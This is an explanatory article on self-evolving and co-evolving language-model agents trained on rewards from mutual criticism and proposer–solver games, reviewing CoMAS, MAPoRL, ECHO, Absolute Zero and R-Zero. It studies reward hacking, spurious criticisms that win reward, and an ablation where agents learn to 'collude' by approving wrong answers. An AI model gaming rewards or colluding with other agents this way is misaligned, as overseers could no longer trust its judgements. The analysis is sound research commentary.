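# Self-evolving and co-evolving language-model agents trained through interaction rewards

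## What it means for language-model agents to train one another

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model given a role, its own prompt and perhaps a memory or tools. Developers usually train models on examples and rewards that come from people or from programs written to supply them. Since about 2024, researchers have also trained groups of agents on rewards that come from the agents' interactions with one another. One agent criticises another's answer, sets it a problem, competes against it or cooperates with it, and a training program uses the outcome to adjust the agents' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. A system is *self-evolving* if it improves from experience it generates, without people writing each training example. It is *co-evolving* if two or more of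 its parts change and each affects what the others learn from.

### One training round

Suppose three agents are asked how many prime numbers are below 30. The first answers nine because it left out 2. The second, prompted to look for flaws, points out the omission. The third reads the question, answer and criticism, and scores the answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 3, where 1 means the criticism identified a fatal mistake and 3 means the answer was correct and the criticism unhelpful. A training program converts the score into rewards: 0 for the answer, 1 for the criticism, and 0 for the scorer, which would have received −1 if its score had been unreadable. The program then adjusts the weights of all three agents.

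Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on rounds of this kind, choosing the agent for each role at random. The training used no answer key, so the rewards would have been the same if the first agent had correctly answered ten and the second had used a spurious objection to persuade the third to give a score of 1.

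### From a reward to new weights

An agent's *policy* is the probability distribution over outputs that its weights define. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $p$ for the prompt and $o$ for an output made of the tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$ The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid p) = \pi_\theta(o_1 \mid p)\,\pi_\theta(o_2 \mid p, o_1)\cdots$$

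The *reward* is a number attached to an output. In the round above, a score of $s$ gives

$$r(\text{answer}) = \frac{s-1}{2}, \qquad r(\text{criticism}) = 1 - r(\text{answer}),$$

so whatever the answer gains, the criticism loses. Game theorists call such a reward zero-sum, up to a constant.

A reward of 1 means little if every output earns 1, so training algorithms compare each reward with a baseline $b$. The difference is the *advantage*:

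$$A = r(o) - b$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the advantage as how much better or worse an action was than the policy's typical action in the same situation, and says the baseline should not be mistaken for a penalty or an extra reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the particular output, subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing its average. This is because the outputs' probabilities sum to one, so changing every output's reward by the same amount has no effect on the average update.

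The *policy-gradient update* then changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid p)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this output more probable, and $\alpha$ is the step size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the product of this gradient and the advantage, which measures how good the output was, as the core of the whole family of algorithms. The update makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the simplest versions, every token of an output receives the same advantage, so the nine primes that the first agent listed correctly become less likely, along with the omission. Most algorithms also clip the update, which limits how far one batch of experience can move the probability of any token.

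Repeated many times, these steps can carry a model a long way from where it started. Many developers therefore keep a frozen copy, the *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$r'(o) = r(o) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)}$$

If the new weights make an answer twenty times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.04 the penalty subtracts 0.12 from the answer's reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is usually called the "KL penalty". Lambert notes that it has become less common as developers have turned to training for reasoning, and that many switch it off entirely. Where they keep it, its effect depends heavily on which copy of the model serves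 as the reference. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty discourages large changes within an iteration but doesn't limit the total change across iterations.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of two algorithms that recur in this field. GRPO takes its baseline from several answers to the same question. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Each answer is compared only with others to the same question, which removes the question's difficulty from the comparison. The other algorithm comes from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It needs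 only one output per prompt and takes the mean and standard deviation over the entire training batch, typically a thousand outputs or more. The drawback is that a failure on a very hard question counts as heavily as a failure on an easy one. The paper also describes a variant that first subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

They object to GRPO because the standard deviation of rewards within a group of four or eight answers is unreliable. When the rewards are nearly equal, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a full-sized update. The measured effect on scores is modest. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model that used Python to solve competition problems, the variant averaged 24.1% across benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO. On a general chat benchmark, the single-output version scored 46.7 and GRPO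 scored 46.8. For agents that talk to one another, the practical reason to prefer REINFORCE++ is that each criticism responds to a particular answer in a particular discussion, so there is usually no group of outputs to the same prompt for GRPO to compare. Xue and colleagues chose REINFORCE++ for this reason.

The scorer learns little from its own reward beyond how to format a score, because every valid score earns the same reward of 0. The baseline is the mean reward across the agent's whole batch, so valid scores can still have a negative advantage. For example, if the batch holds equal numbers of answers, criticisms and valid scores, and answers and criticisms earn one half on average, the baseline is one third and every valid score falls below it by the same amount. The resulting updates largely cancel on average. The scorer's standards can still shift, because training on answers and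 criticisms changes the same weights.

### Whose weights change

"Multi-agent" systems differ in which models learn, and in many of them none do. AutoGen and MetaGPT, two software frameworks for building applications out of several models, assign roles and pass messages without changing the models' weights. *AgentJet* (2026) classes them as orchestration tools that are not designed mainly to train several policies. Interaction without training can still raise or lower scores. Xue and colleagues' untrained 3-billion-parameter agents solved 51.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, when each worked alone, 55.0% when they debated, and 38.4% in an AutoGen arrangement. A gain from training should therefore be measured against untrained agents in the same arrangement. Training also makes changes permanent, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026)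 contrasts a frozen model, which developers can steer only by prompting, with a trainable one that can turn feedback into lasting behaviour.

Self-evolution can also involve a single changing model that trains on its own outputs, for instance by sampling many answers to a question and reinforcing those that agree with the majority. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies itself based on its own experience or feedback in order to perform better in future. They also require that the changes depend on that experience, that they alter the policy persistently, and that the system do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. The persistence requirement excludes agents that only converse. Initiative is harder to judge because most published systems work through question sets and schedules that people chose,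 and Gao and colleagues include such systems as "proto-evolution".

In other systems several agents work together but only one learns. The largest well-documented case is Agent Swarm, described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) and built around a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An orchestrator agent splits a task and creates sub-agents that work on the pieces in parallel. During training the developers updated only the orchestrator, freezing the sub-agents and treating their outputs as observations, much like web search results. They cited unstable training and the difficulty of assigning credit, since a final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents did badly, and wrong even if some did well. On broad search tasks the swarm reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 79.0%, against 72.8% for a single agent, with up to 4.5 times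 less delay. The developers did once replace small sub-agents with larger ones, but the sub-agents learned nothing from the orchestrator. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) lists a similar design in AggLM, which trains the model that combines candidate solutions and, in its main experiments, leaves the model that writes them fixed.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, an August 2026 survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues, defines co-evolution by two conditions. At least two units of the system must change from one step to the next, and evolutionary pressure must run in both directions between them, so that each keeps reshaping how the other develops. The first condition is easy to verify by comparing weights. The second is a causal claim, since two models trained side by side without interacting would both change but not co-evolve. The natural test is to repeat the training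 with one partner frozen and see whether the other develops differently.

The definition allows agents to share one set of weights if their prompts, tools or memories give them different roles or objectives. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained such a system, with a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. The agents received one collective reward from the task, and every token that any of them produced was given the same advantage. The Kimi Team had avoided this kind of joint training. After the training, the nine-agent organisation beat a single agent running on the same weights on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by a mean of 3.6 points. The organisation software did not help models without that training, and it lowered the scores of two of them on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. Joint training can evidently work at this size, but the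 comparison does not show whether it works better than training the coordinator alone.

Sharing weights can make agents behave identically. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes teams in which this happens because the updates for different roles average out, and it gives each agent a separate trainable component on top of a shared frozen base to prevent it. Zarov and colleagues used agents that differed only in their context and still observed a growing division of labour. Scale may explain the different results, since the first project used small models in simple games and the second used a large model on tasks lasting hours.

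Products that run many agents at once are weak evidence about agents training one another. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which run coding agents in parallel. Zhang found that the material describes how the agents work together but doesn't disclose whether the companies trained them to do so.

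Zong and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness" of memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows, and count a change in either as evolution of the agent. For example, an agent that writes itself a note and consults it the next week has changed in a way that matters to its users. Misevolution, in which self-evolution leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour, can also arise through memory or tools. The subject here is the training of the model's weights. A person can open a memory file and delete the offending line, but a change in the weights has no single line to find and delete, and it can alter the model's responses to prompts quite unlike those it trained on.

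### Where the reward comes from

Xue and colleagues sort training rewards by source into three types. The oldest type is external: a known answer, a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a separate reward model trained beforehand to score outputs. Rewards from known answers or tests are hard to dispute and drove much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and coding, but someone has to supply the answers or write the tests.

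A model can instead supply its own signal. Some methods reward answers in which the model has high confidence, measured by its token probabilities. Others take a majority vote. If a model answers a question eight times and gives "12" five times and "15" three times, the training program uses "12" as a *pseudo-label*, an answer treated as if it were known to be correct, and rewards the five answers that match. Voting works when the model's most common answer is correct, and otherwise it reinforces the most common error. It also needs answers that a program can compare. When Xue and colleagues compared their own method with a majority-vote method called TTRL, they had to substitute dummy rewards on the coding and science tasks, where voting could not work.

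Interaction between agents is the third source, and it appeals because it could cover tasks that the other two leave out. A legal argument, a research plan or a summary of a long dispute has no answer key, and good versions differ from one another, so voting does not help either. Expert graders are slow and expensive, whereas another agent can read such a text and object to it for the cost of running a model. Xue and colleagues also cite how people learn from team discussion without an oracle to judge every contribution.

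The analogy with human teams is loose, because they eventually face outside constraints such as a customer, an experiment or a deadline. The argument depends on the narrower premise that finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one. Criticism brings new information into training if a model can recognise flaws in an answer that it could not have written correctly, but the group has nothing to learn from if the model's judgement fails on the same problems as its answers. It is hard to tell from the published tests how often the premise holds on open-ended tasks. Xue and colleagues present their method as suitable for problems whose solutions are hard to verify, yet all seven of their benchmarks have answer keys or program tests, which are necessary for measuring progress.

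The sources of reward also mix. The agents in *Avalon-M1* interact constantly, but their reward comes from the task. In a game between two models, the reward depends on how they act toward each other, but rules that neither can change determine the winner.

### Ancestry

The idea began with games of that kind. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's IBM program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Around the same time, Daniel Hillis evolved solutions to a computing problem alongside "parasites", test cases that evolved to defeat them. Generative adversarial networks (2014) paired a network that produces fake images with a second that learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go through self-play, starting with only the rules.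 Two years later, OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek players learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers responded by using ramps. In 2024, SPAG extended the approach to language models with a word game that, as Zong and colleagues recount, trains both players: one knows a secret word and tries to trick its opponent into saying it, while the opponent tries to work out what the word is. In each of these cases, something outside the players determined the result, such as the rules, a simulator or the known origin of an image. In training on discussion, as in *CoMAS*, another language model determines it.

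## Rewards from discussion and mutual criticism

When one language model rewards another, the results of training depend on how well the model giving the reward can judge. CoMAS, the system from the opening example, is a good case for examining this because Xue and colleagues published its prompts, several full discussions and a comparison of its rewards with the true answers.

### How a discussion becomes a reward

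CoMAS runs eight rounds of discussion on each question. In each round, three agents are drawn at random from a pool of four, each with its own copy of the weights. The first reads the question and the last two rounds of discussion, then writes a solution. The second criticises the solution, following a prompt that asks for "every possible error and defect". The third reads the question, the solution and the criticism, but does not see the correct answer, and gives a score of 1, 2 or 3. The solution and the criticism then join the discussion that the next solver reads. Because the draws are independent, the same agent can fill several roles in a round. On average, an agent scores its own solution in 25% of rounds, and only 37.5% of rounds involve three different agents.

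The three possible scores divide the reward as follows:

| Score | Meaning | Solution's reward | Criticism's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and no objection holds | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The criticism found minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

A critic therefore gets no reward for confirming that a correct solution is correct. It gets more for raising a small objection, which may bring a score of 2, and more still for convincing the scorer of a fatal mistake that isn't there. Xue and colleagues deliberately made the critic adversarial to counter language models' tendency to agree with what they read.

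One published discussion is about finding the length of a copper wire 0.25 mm thick with a mass of 22 g. The correct length is about 5,000 cm. The first solution used a radius ten times too large and arrived at 49.14 cm. The critic caught the error and the scorer gave a 1, so the solution earned 0 and the criticism 1. The second solution correctly gave 5,000 cm. Its critic raised minor objections to the unit conversion and rounding, then endorsed the same figure. The scorer gave a 2, so the solution and the criticism each earned 0.5. The third solution contained an arithmetic error and gave 4,840 cm, about 3% too short. Its critic stated the correct cross-section of the wire but used it in a nonsensical calculation that produced 2.38 cm. The scorer rejected the criticism and gave a 3, so this slightly wrong solution earned 1, twice as much as the correct one.

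Training does not correct such a score, because the scorer loses reward only when its score is unreadable, not when it is inaccurate. Xue and colleagues chose this rule to keep scorers neutral. One advantage is that an agent gains nothing on the scoring step by being generous when it happens to score its own solution.

### How accurate the rewards were

Xue and colleagues periodically checked the rewards against true answers during training, treating each reward as a judgment that a solution was correct or incorrect. Before training, 38.4% of answers to the validation questions were correct, as were 39.5% of the solutions judged correct. After 30 updates, the figures were 45.8% and 50.1%. If the judgments had been random, the two figures would have been about equal each time.

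The share of correct solutions that the rewards marked as correct started at 20.3%, peaked at 38.1% after ten updates and fell to 29.0% by the thirtieth. If all these figures describe the same set of solutions, they imply that the rewards also marked 19% of wrong solutions as correct at the start and 24% at the end.

Xue and colleagues attribute the rise in performance to more accurate rewards rather than to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The rewards did become more accurate, but half of the approved solutions were still wrong at the end. A signal this weak can still train a model, because scoring errors unrelated to an answer's content tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of outputs, while a small, steady preference for correct answers accumulates. Consistent scoring errors do not cancel out, and training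 on them reinforces the same mistakes in the solvers.

### What the agents gained

The four 3-billion-parameter agents trained on 2,000 questions: 600 in competition mathematics, 600 in programming and 800 in science. They made one pass through the questions, in about 31 batches of 64. Xue and colleagues include a KL penalty in their formula but set its weight to zero, so the reward did not penalize the agents for moving away from the starting model.

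They then tested the agents on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, using four setups: a single answer from one agent, the most common of several answers from one agent, a user-and-assistant conversation between two agents (AutoGen), and a group debate. They compared the results with three rival training methods. In SRLM, a model grades its own answers and learns to prefer the ones it graded higher. TTRL rewards agreement with the majority answer. MAPoRL trains agents to debate, and in this comparison a program checked their answers against the known ones. The table gives each method's average change from the untrained agents across the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

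| Method | Single answer | Majority vote | AutoGen | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMAS | +1.5 | +2.0 | +9.8 | +1.8 |
| MAPoRL | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| TTRL | +0.8 | +1.3 | −6.0 | +1.2 |
| SRLM | −0.1 | +0.8 | +3.3 | +0.3 |

CoMAS is the most consistent of the four and the only one that beat the untrained agents in all 28 combinations of benchmark and arrangement. However, in the three arrangements other than AutoGen, one of its rivals had the best score in 11 of 21 cases. TTRL led on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, with 88.2% under majority voting against 87.2% for CoMAS. MAPoRL led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in all three arrangements.

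Most of these gains are small enough to raise the question of whether they are due to chance. The 6.1-point gain in debate on HumanEval, for instance, amounts to ten of 164 programming problems. Xue and colleagues repeated the single-answer evaluation with five random seeds and reported means and standard deviations, but no formal test. The mean score rose from 83.7% to 84.7% on GSM8K, with standard deviations of about 0.4, and from 69.8% to 74.2% on HumanEval, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.1. On every benchmark the gain over the untrained model is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in sampling the answers. The lead over the best rival is much less certain. On MATH-500, CoMAS averaged 53.1% and TTRL 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 for TTRL. The repeated evaluations also used the same trained agents each time, so they do not show how much the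 results would vary if the training were repeated.

CoMAS also improved a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by an average of 1.5 points on single answers, 1.2 with majority voting, 1.6 in AutoGen and 0.8 in debate. No score fell. Xue and colleagues did not train the rival methods at this size.

### The AutoGen result

The largest improvement in the results is on GSM8K in the AutoGen arrangement, where training raised accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4%. But a single untrained agent scored 84.0% on the same benchmark. Accuracy had dropped 31 points when two such agents were put into conversation, and training recovered about 20 of them. A single trained agent scored 85.4%, only 1.4 points more than an untrained one.

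Much of the 20-point gain therefore seems to come from fixing coordination problems rather than improving arithmetic. The strongest evidence comes from a version of CoMAS with only one agent, which solved, criticised and scored its own work. Its GSM8K score in AutoGen rose by 20.8 points, slightly more than with four agents, while its single-answer score fell by 0.8 points.

The 7-billion-parameter model's results fit the same pattern. Before training, it already scored 87.4% on GSM8K in AutoGen, close to the 88.4% it scored alone, so training had little to repair and added only 2.6 points.

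AutoGen can also lower the performance of much larger models. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 multi-agent methods in a common codebase, which Xue and colleagues also used for their tests. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, AutoGen averaged 53.8% over ten benchmarks, against 58.9% for a single model. It scored 51.2% on HumanEval, against 85.4% for the single model, though both scored 72.8% on the MATH benchmark. Outperforming an untrained AutoGen pair is therefore weak evidence that training has made the agents more capable than one model working alone.

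It is less clear what the training repaired. The agents may have learned to keep a correct answer when their partner questions it, or something as simple as stating the final answer in a form that the grader recognises. Huang and colleagues found that the MATH score of another multi-agent system, AgentVerse, fell from 79.0% to 25.6% when they replaced a language-model grader with a rule-based one. Better coordination is still useful to anyone who needs several agents to work together, but on arithmetic problems of this kind, the trained pair remained 13 points worse than one trained agent.

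### Removing the scorer or the critic

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Xue and colleagues trained two simplified versions. In one, they removed the scorer and had the critics judge each solution "correct" or "incorrect". A solution's reward was the share of verdicts that called it correct, and each verdict was rewarded for agreeing with the others. The average reward started near 0.8 and climbed toward 1 as the critics came to approve every solution.

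Critics earn the full reward whenever they all agree, but a solution earns the full reward if they all approve it and nothing if they all reject it. Since each agent plays both roles, unanimous approval earns them the most reward, and it requires no knowledge of the subject. Xue and colleagues describe the result in their conference slides as agents learning to "collude", but the rewards are enough to produce it without any plan by the agents. In one published example, the task was to calculate the Hall voltage, a tiny voltage that a magnetic field produces across a strip carrying current. The solution's answer was 0.95 volts, roughly 60,000 times too high. One critic approved it outright. The other first reported a calculation error, then repeated the same calculation and approved the solution as well.

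In the other version, they removed the critic and agents scored the solutions directly. The average reward again started near 0.8, but this time it fell. Xue and colleagues conclude that the judges grew steadily stricter, and one example supports this. A solution to a chemistry problem gave 0.323 moles, where an exact calculation gives 0.325. The judge gave it the lowest score, partly because of an approximation the solution had not made.

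This drift is harder to explain than the slide into approval. As the method is described, a judge earned nothing extra for giving a low score. The solutions may also have become worse, which would have lowered even a consistent judge's scores. On HumanEval, this version's single-answer accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Harsher judging and worse solutions would need different remedies, and telling them apart would require scoring the same set of solutions at each stage of training.

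Averaged over the seven benchmarks, single-answer accuracy fell by 0.8 points without the critic and hardly changed without the scorer, whereas the full method gained 1.5 points. This comparison probably overstates the full method's advantage, because Xue and colleagues state that they used two agents for these ablations, but the 1.5-point gain comes from the four-agent version. Two-agent CoMAS gained only 0.3 points. The reward curves and sample discussions are better evidence than the score differences that the simplified rewards fail.

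The full method's own reward curve is much less informative. The rewards for a solution and its criticism always add up to 1, so their joint average is 0.5 whatever the agents do, even if the scorers give every solution a 1. Xue and colleagues cite the curve's steady average, near 0.5, as a sign of stable training, but it would look the same if training were unstable. The comparison with true answers is more useful. Its figures imply that the share of solutions approved fell from about 35% at the tenth update to 26% at the thirtieth, even as accuracy rose. The full method may therefore also drift somewhat toward strictness. Training ended about one update after the thirtieth, so it is unknown whether the drift would have continued.

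### More agents and different agents

Gains generally grew with the number of agents. The average improvement on single answers was 0.1 points with one agent, 0.3 with two and 1.5 with four. The corresponding figures were −0.2, 0.9 and 2.0 with majority voting, −0.2, 1.2 and 1.8 in debate, and 7.9, 9.7 and 9.8 in AutoGen.

Xue and colleagues attribute the trend to richer interaction, but agents in larger groups also received more training. The number of rounds per question was twice the number of agents, so a lone agent had two rounds and a group of four had eight. The total number of training outputs rose from 48,000 to 768,000, or four times as many per agent. The results cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of extra training unless the lone agent gets as much experience as each member of the group. The extra agents also quadrupled memory use, from 120 to 480 gigabytes, although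 parallel processing kept the training time close to 12 hours.

Diversity looks more promising. Xue and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from a different developer, and compared the pair with two copies of Qwen. The mixed pair gained 2.2 points on single answers, against 0.3 for the identical pair. With majority voting it gained 2.8 against 0.9, and in debate 2.1 against 1.2. It also outperformed the four identical agents in all three arrangements, although they had produced four times as many training outputs. This would be expected if criticism works by exposing errors that the solver misses, since models with different training are less likely to miss the same errors.

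The exception is AutoGen, where the mixed pair gained 6.6 points and the identical pair 9.7. The mixed pair did no better on any of the seven benchmarks, despite the paper's statement that it was consistently ahead. The comparison also lacks an untrained mixed pair, so part of the mixed pair's gain in debate could come from combining two different models rather than from training them together. The paper tests only one mixed pairing, so the advantage might come from Llama as a partner more than from diversity in general.

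### Judgement from outside the discussion

MAPoRL uses a similar exchange but relies on a separate verifier, trained to assess whether answers are correct. Several models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns, revising their answers as they go. The verifier scores the result, and the models earn extra reward for correcting mistakes and for persuading one another. All the models train together.

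Rewarding persuasion is risky unless something establishes which side was right. In CoMAS, a spurious objection earns a reward if the scorer accepts it. In MAPoRL, a reliable verifier would give a lower score to an answer that such an objection had made worse, so persuasion would be rewarded mainly when it leads toward the truth. But a reliable verifier is hard to get. It has to be trained on answers of known quality, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training data. The agents may also find wrong answers that it scores highly.

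Xue and colleagues' comparison removed this difficulty by replacing MAPoRL's verifier with a program that had the correct answers. This made MAPoRL's rewards more reliable than in its original design, and far more reliable than those of CoMAS. CoMAS still gained more on single answers, by 2.0 points compared with 1.3 for MAPoRL over the five evaluations. Because CoMAS also trained its agents to write criticisms, and the two methods arranged their discussions differently, this result does not show that agents' opinions make better rewards than facts. It shows only that correct rewards alone did not guarantee a larger gain in a short run on a small model.

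A third design changes what the critic earns. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, pay the critic for helping the solver, in a system called ECHO. The solver first attempts a task, and an external reward model gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes several alternative critiques. The solver tries again with each one, and the reward model scores each new attempt as $s_r$. The critic's reward is

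$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant that keeps the formula finite when a score reaches 1. The reward is positive if the second attempt is better, negative if it is worse and zero if nothing changes. It also gives more weight to improvements near the top. With $\eta$ at 0.01, raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic about 0.06, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.61. Li and colleagues want the critic to keep looking for subtle flaws once the obvious ones have gone.

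Here the critic and the solver are both rewarded when the solver's next attempt improves. The critic gets no reward for inventing a flaw unless that improvement follows, and it is penalized if the solver accepts the objection and spoils a good attempt. This removes the incentive, present in CoMAS, to attack correct work, but only because the external scores distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

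Li and colleagues tested ECHO on online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and multi-step search. With Qwen3-4B in both roles, ECHO averaged 77.9, against 70.6 for ordinary GRPO training with the same budget. The largest gain was in search, from 33.3 to 47.3. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 79.0 and 74.1. GRPO had no critic, so these differences measure the effect of the whole cycle of criticism and revision, not of training the critic alone.

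Li and colleagues froze the critic and found that its advice became less useful as the solver improved. Early mistakes are coarse and general hints can fix them, but later ones are subtle and hard to locate. A frozen judge can also limit the solver. In the experiments in *J-Zero* (2026), improvement stalled once the solver reached the level of its fixed judge. Both results favour letting the evaluator learn, but they don't establish what it should learn from. ECHO's critic learns from external scores, which the scorer in CoMAS doesn't have.

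The designs therefore differ in how they judge whether an answer is right. CoMAS uses a model no stronger than the solver, helped by an objection that may itself be wrong. MAPoRL uses a verifier trained in advance to tell right answers from wrong ones, and ECHO uses a reward model that can rank two attempts at the same task. On open-ended tasks, MAPoRL and ECHO would need a trustworthy grader before training could begin. CoMAS could start without one, but without an answer key its developers could not discover that their rewards approved wrong solutions almost as often as correct ones.

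## Rewards for setting and solving problems

The researchers chose the 2,000 questions that the CoMAS agents trained on. In a proposer–solver system, an agent called the proposer writes the problems instead, and the solver attempts each one several times. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on the share of answers that are correct. A problem that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing for difficulty, so the proposer has to write harder problems as the solver improves. Such a system needs a way to decide which answers are correct and a formula for turning the solver's success rate into the proposer's reward.

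### Running code to find the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took the answers from a Python interpreter. A single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, the input 1, 2, 3 gives 14. In one type of problem, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The interpreter checks that input by running the program on it, so the list 3, 2, 1 is as good an answer as the original. In the third type, the solver sees some input–output pairs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

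The proposer doesn't have to predict its program's output correctly, because the interpreter runs the program and supplies the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash or use packages that could harm the computer. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no fixed answer.

The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong answer, and -1 for an answer in the wrong format. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer was shown samples of its earlier problems and asked to write something different.

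With Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained only on programs. Larger coding models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points.

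Problems that the Absolute Zero model set itself were about as useful for training as human-made sets, at least on the coding and mathematics benchmarks tested. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points in coding and 10.9 in mathematics, for an average of about 46.8%. Two earlier models started from the same point but trained on curated problems. Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points below ORZ, the best of the earlier models compared, which used 57,000 mathematics problems, and half a point above SimpleRL-Zoo, which used 8,500. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the 50.4% average of their 7-billion-parameter coding model, which is 1.8 points above ORZ, but that model started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B.

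### Replacing the interpreter with a vote

Most questions have no program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used majority voting instead. They started with two copies of the same model, one as proposer and one as solver, and trained them in turn on mathematics problems. While the proposer trains, the solver's weights stay fixed. It answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If $\hat p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is

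$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. A penalty for repetition then reduces the reward. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-duplicates of one another, each of them loses 0.25.

The proposer is then fixed and writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on any answer the proposer had in mind.

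The quantity $\hat p$ therefore measures how often the solver's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. If the solver makes the same mistake ten times, the question counts as easy. If the wording allows two readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the proposer earns the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also removes ambiguous and badly posed questions, because such questions tend to produce low agreement. The filter does remove questions whose answers scatter widely, but a question with two plausible readings would pass. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several variants of the solver, to get more information from the vote.

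Over three rounds of training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 48.6 to 53.7. The paper's abstract gives Qwen3-4B-Base's gain as 6.5 points, but its results table implies 7.4. Two OctoThinker models, derived from Llama, gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. With questions from an untrained proposer, the larger Qwen model still reached 52.1, so much of its improvement did not depend on training the proposer. The smaller Qwen model reached 45.0 with those questions.

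In tests on the smaller model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average by 3.3 points. Removing the filter lowered it by 1.7 points and general reasoning by 4.5. Even with both safeguards, scores eventually declined as the rounds continued.

### Turning difficulty into a reward

Two other systems calculate the difficulty reward differently. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer also searches, and writes a question and its answer. The solver attempts the question five times, and a program counts how many attempts match the proposer's answer. If $k$ attempts match, the difficulty reward is $(5-k)/4$ for $k$ from 1 to 4, and 0 otherwise. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores each answer, and the difficulty reward is one minus the mean score.

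The table gives the four difficulty rewards, before any penalties or bonuses, for a question that the solver attempts five times. The values for Multi-Agent Evolve rest on the assumption that the judge gives 1 to each matching answer and 0 to the others.

| Matching answers | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Multi-Agent Evolve | Dr. Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | cannot occur | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
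| 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
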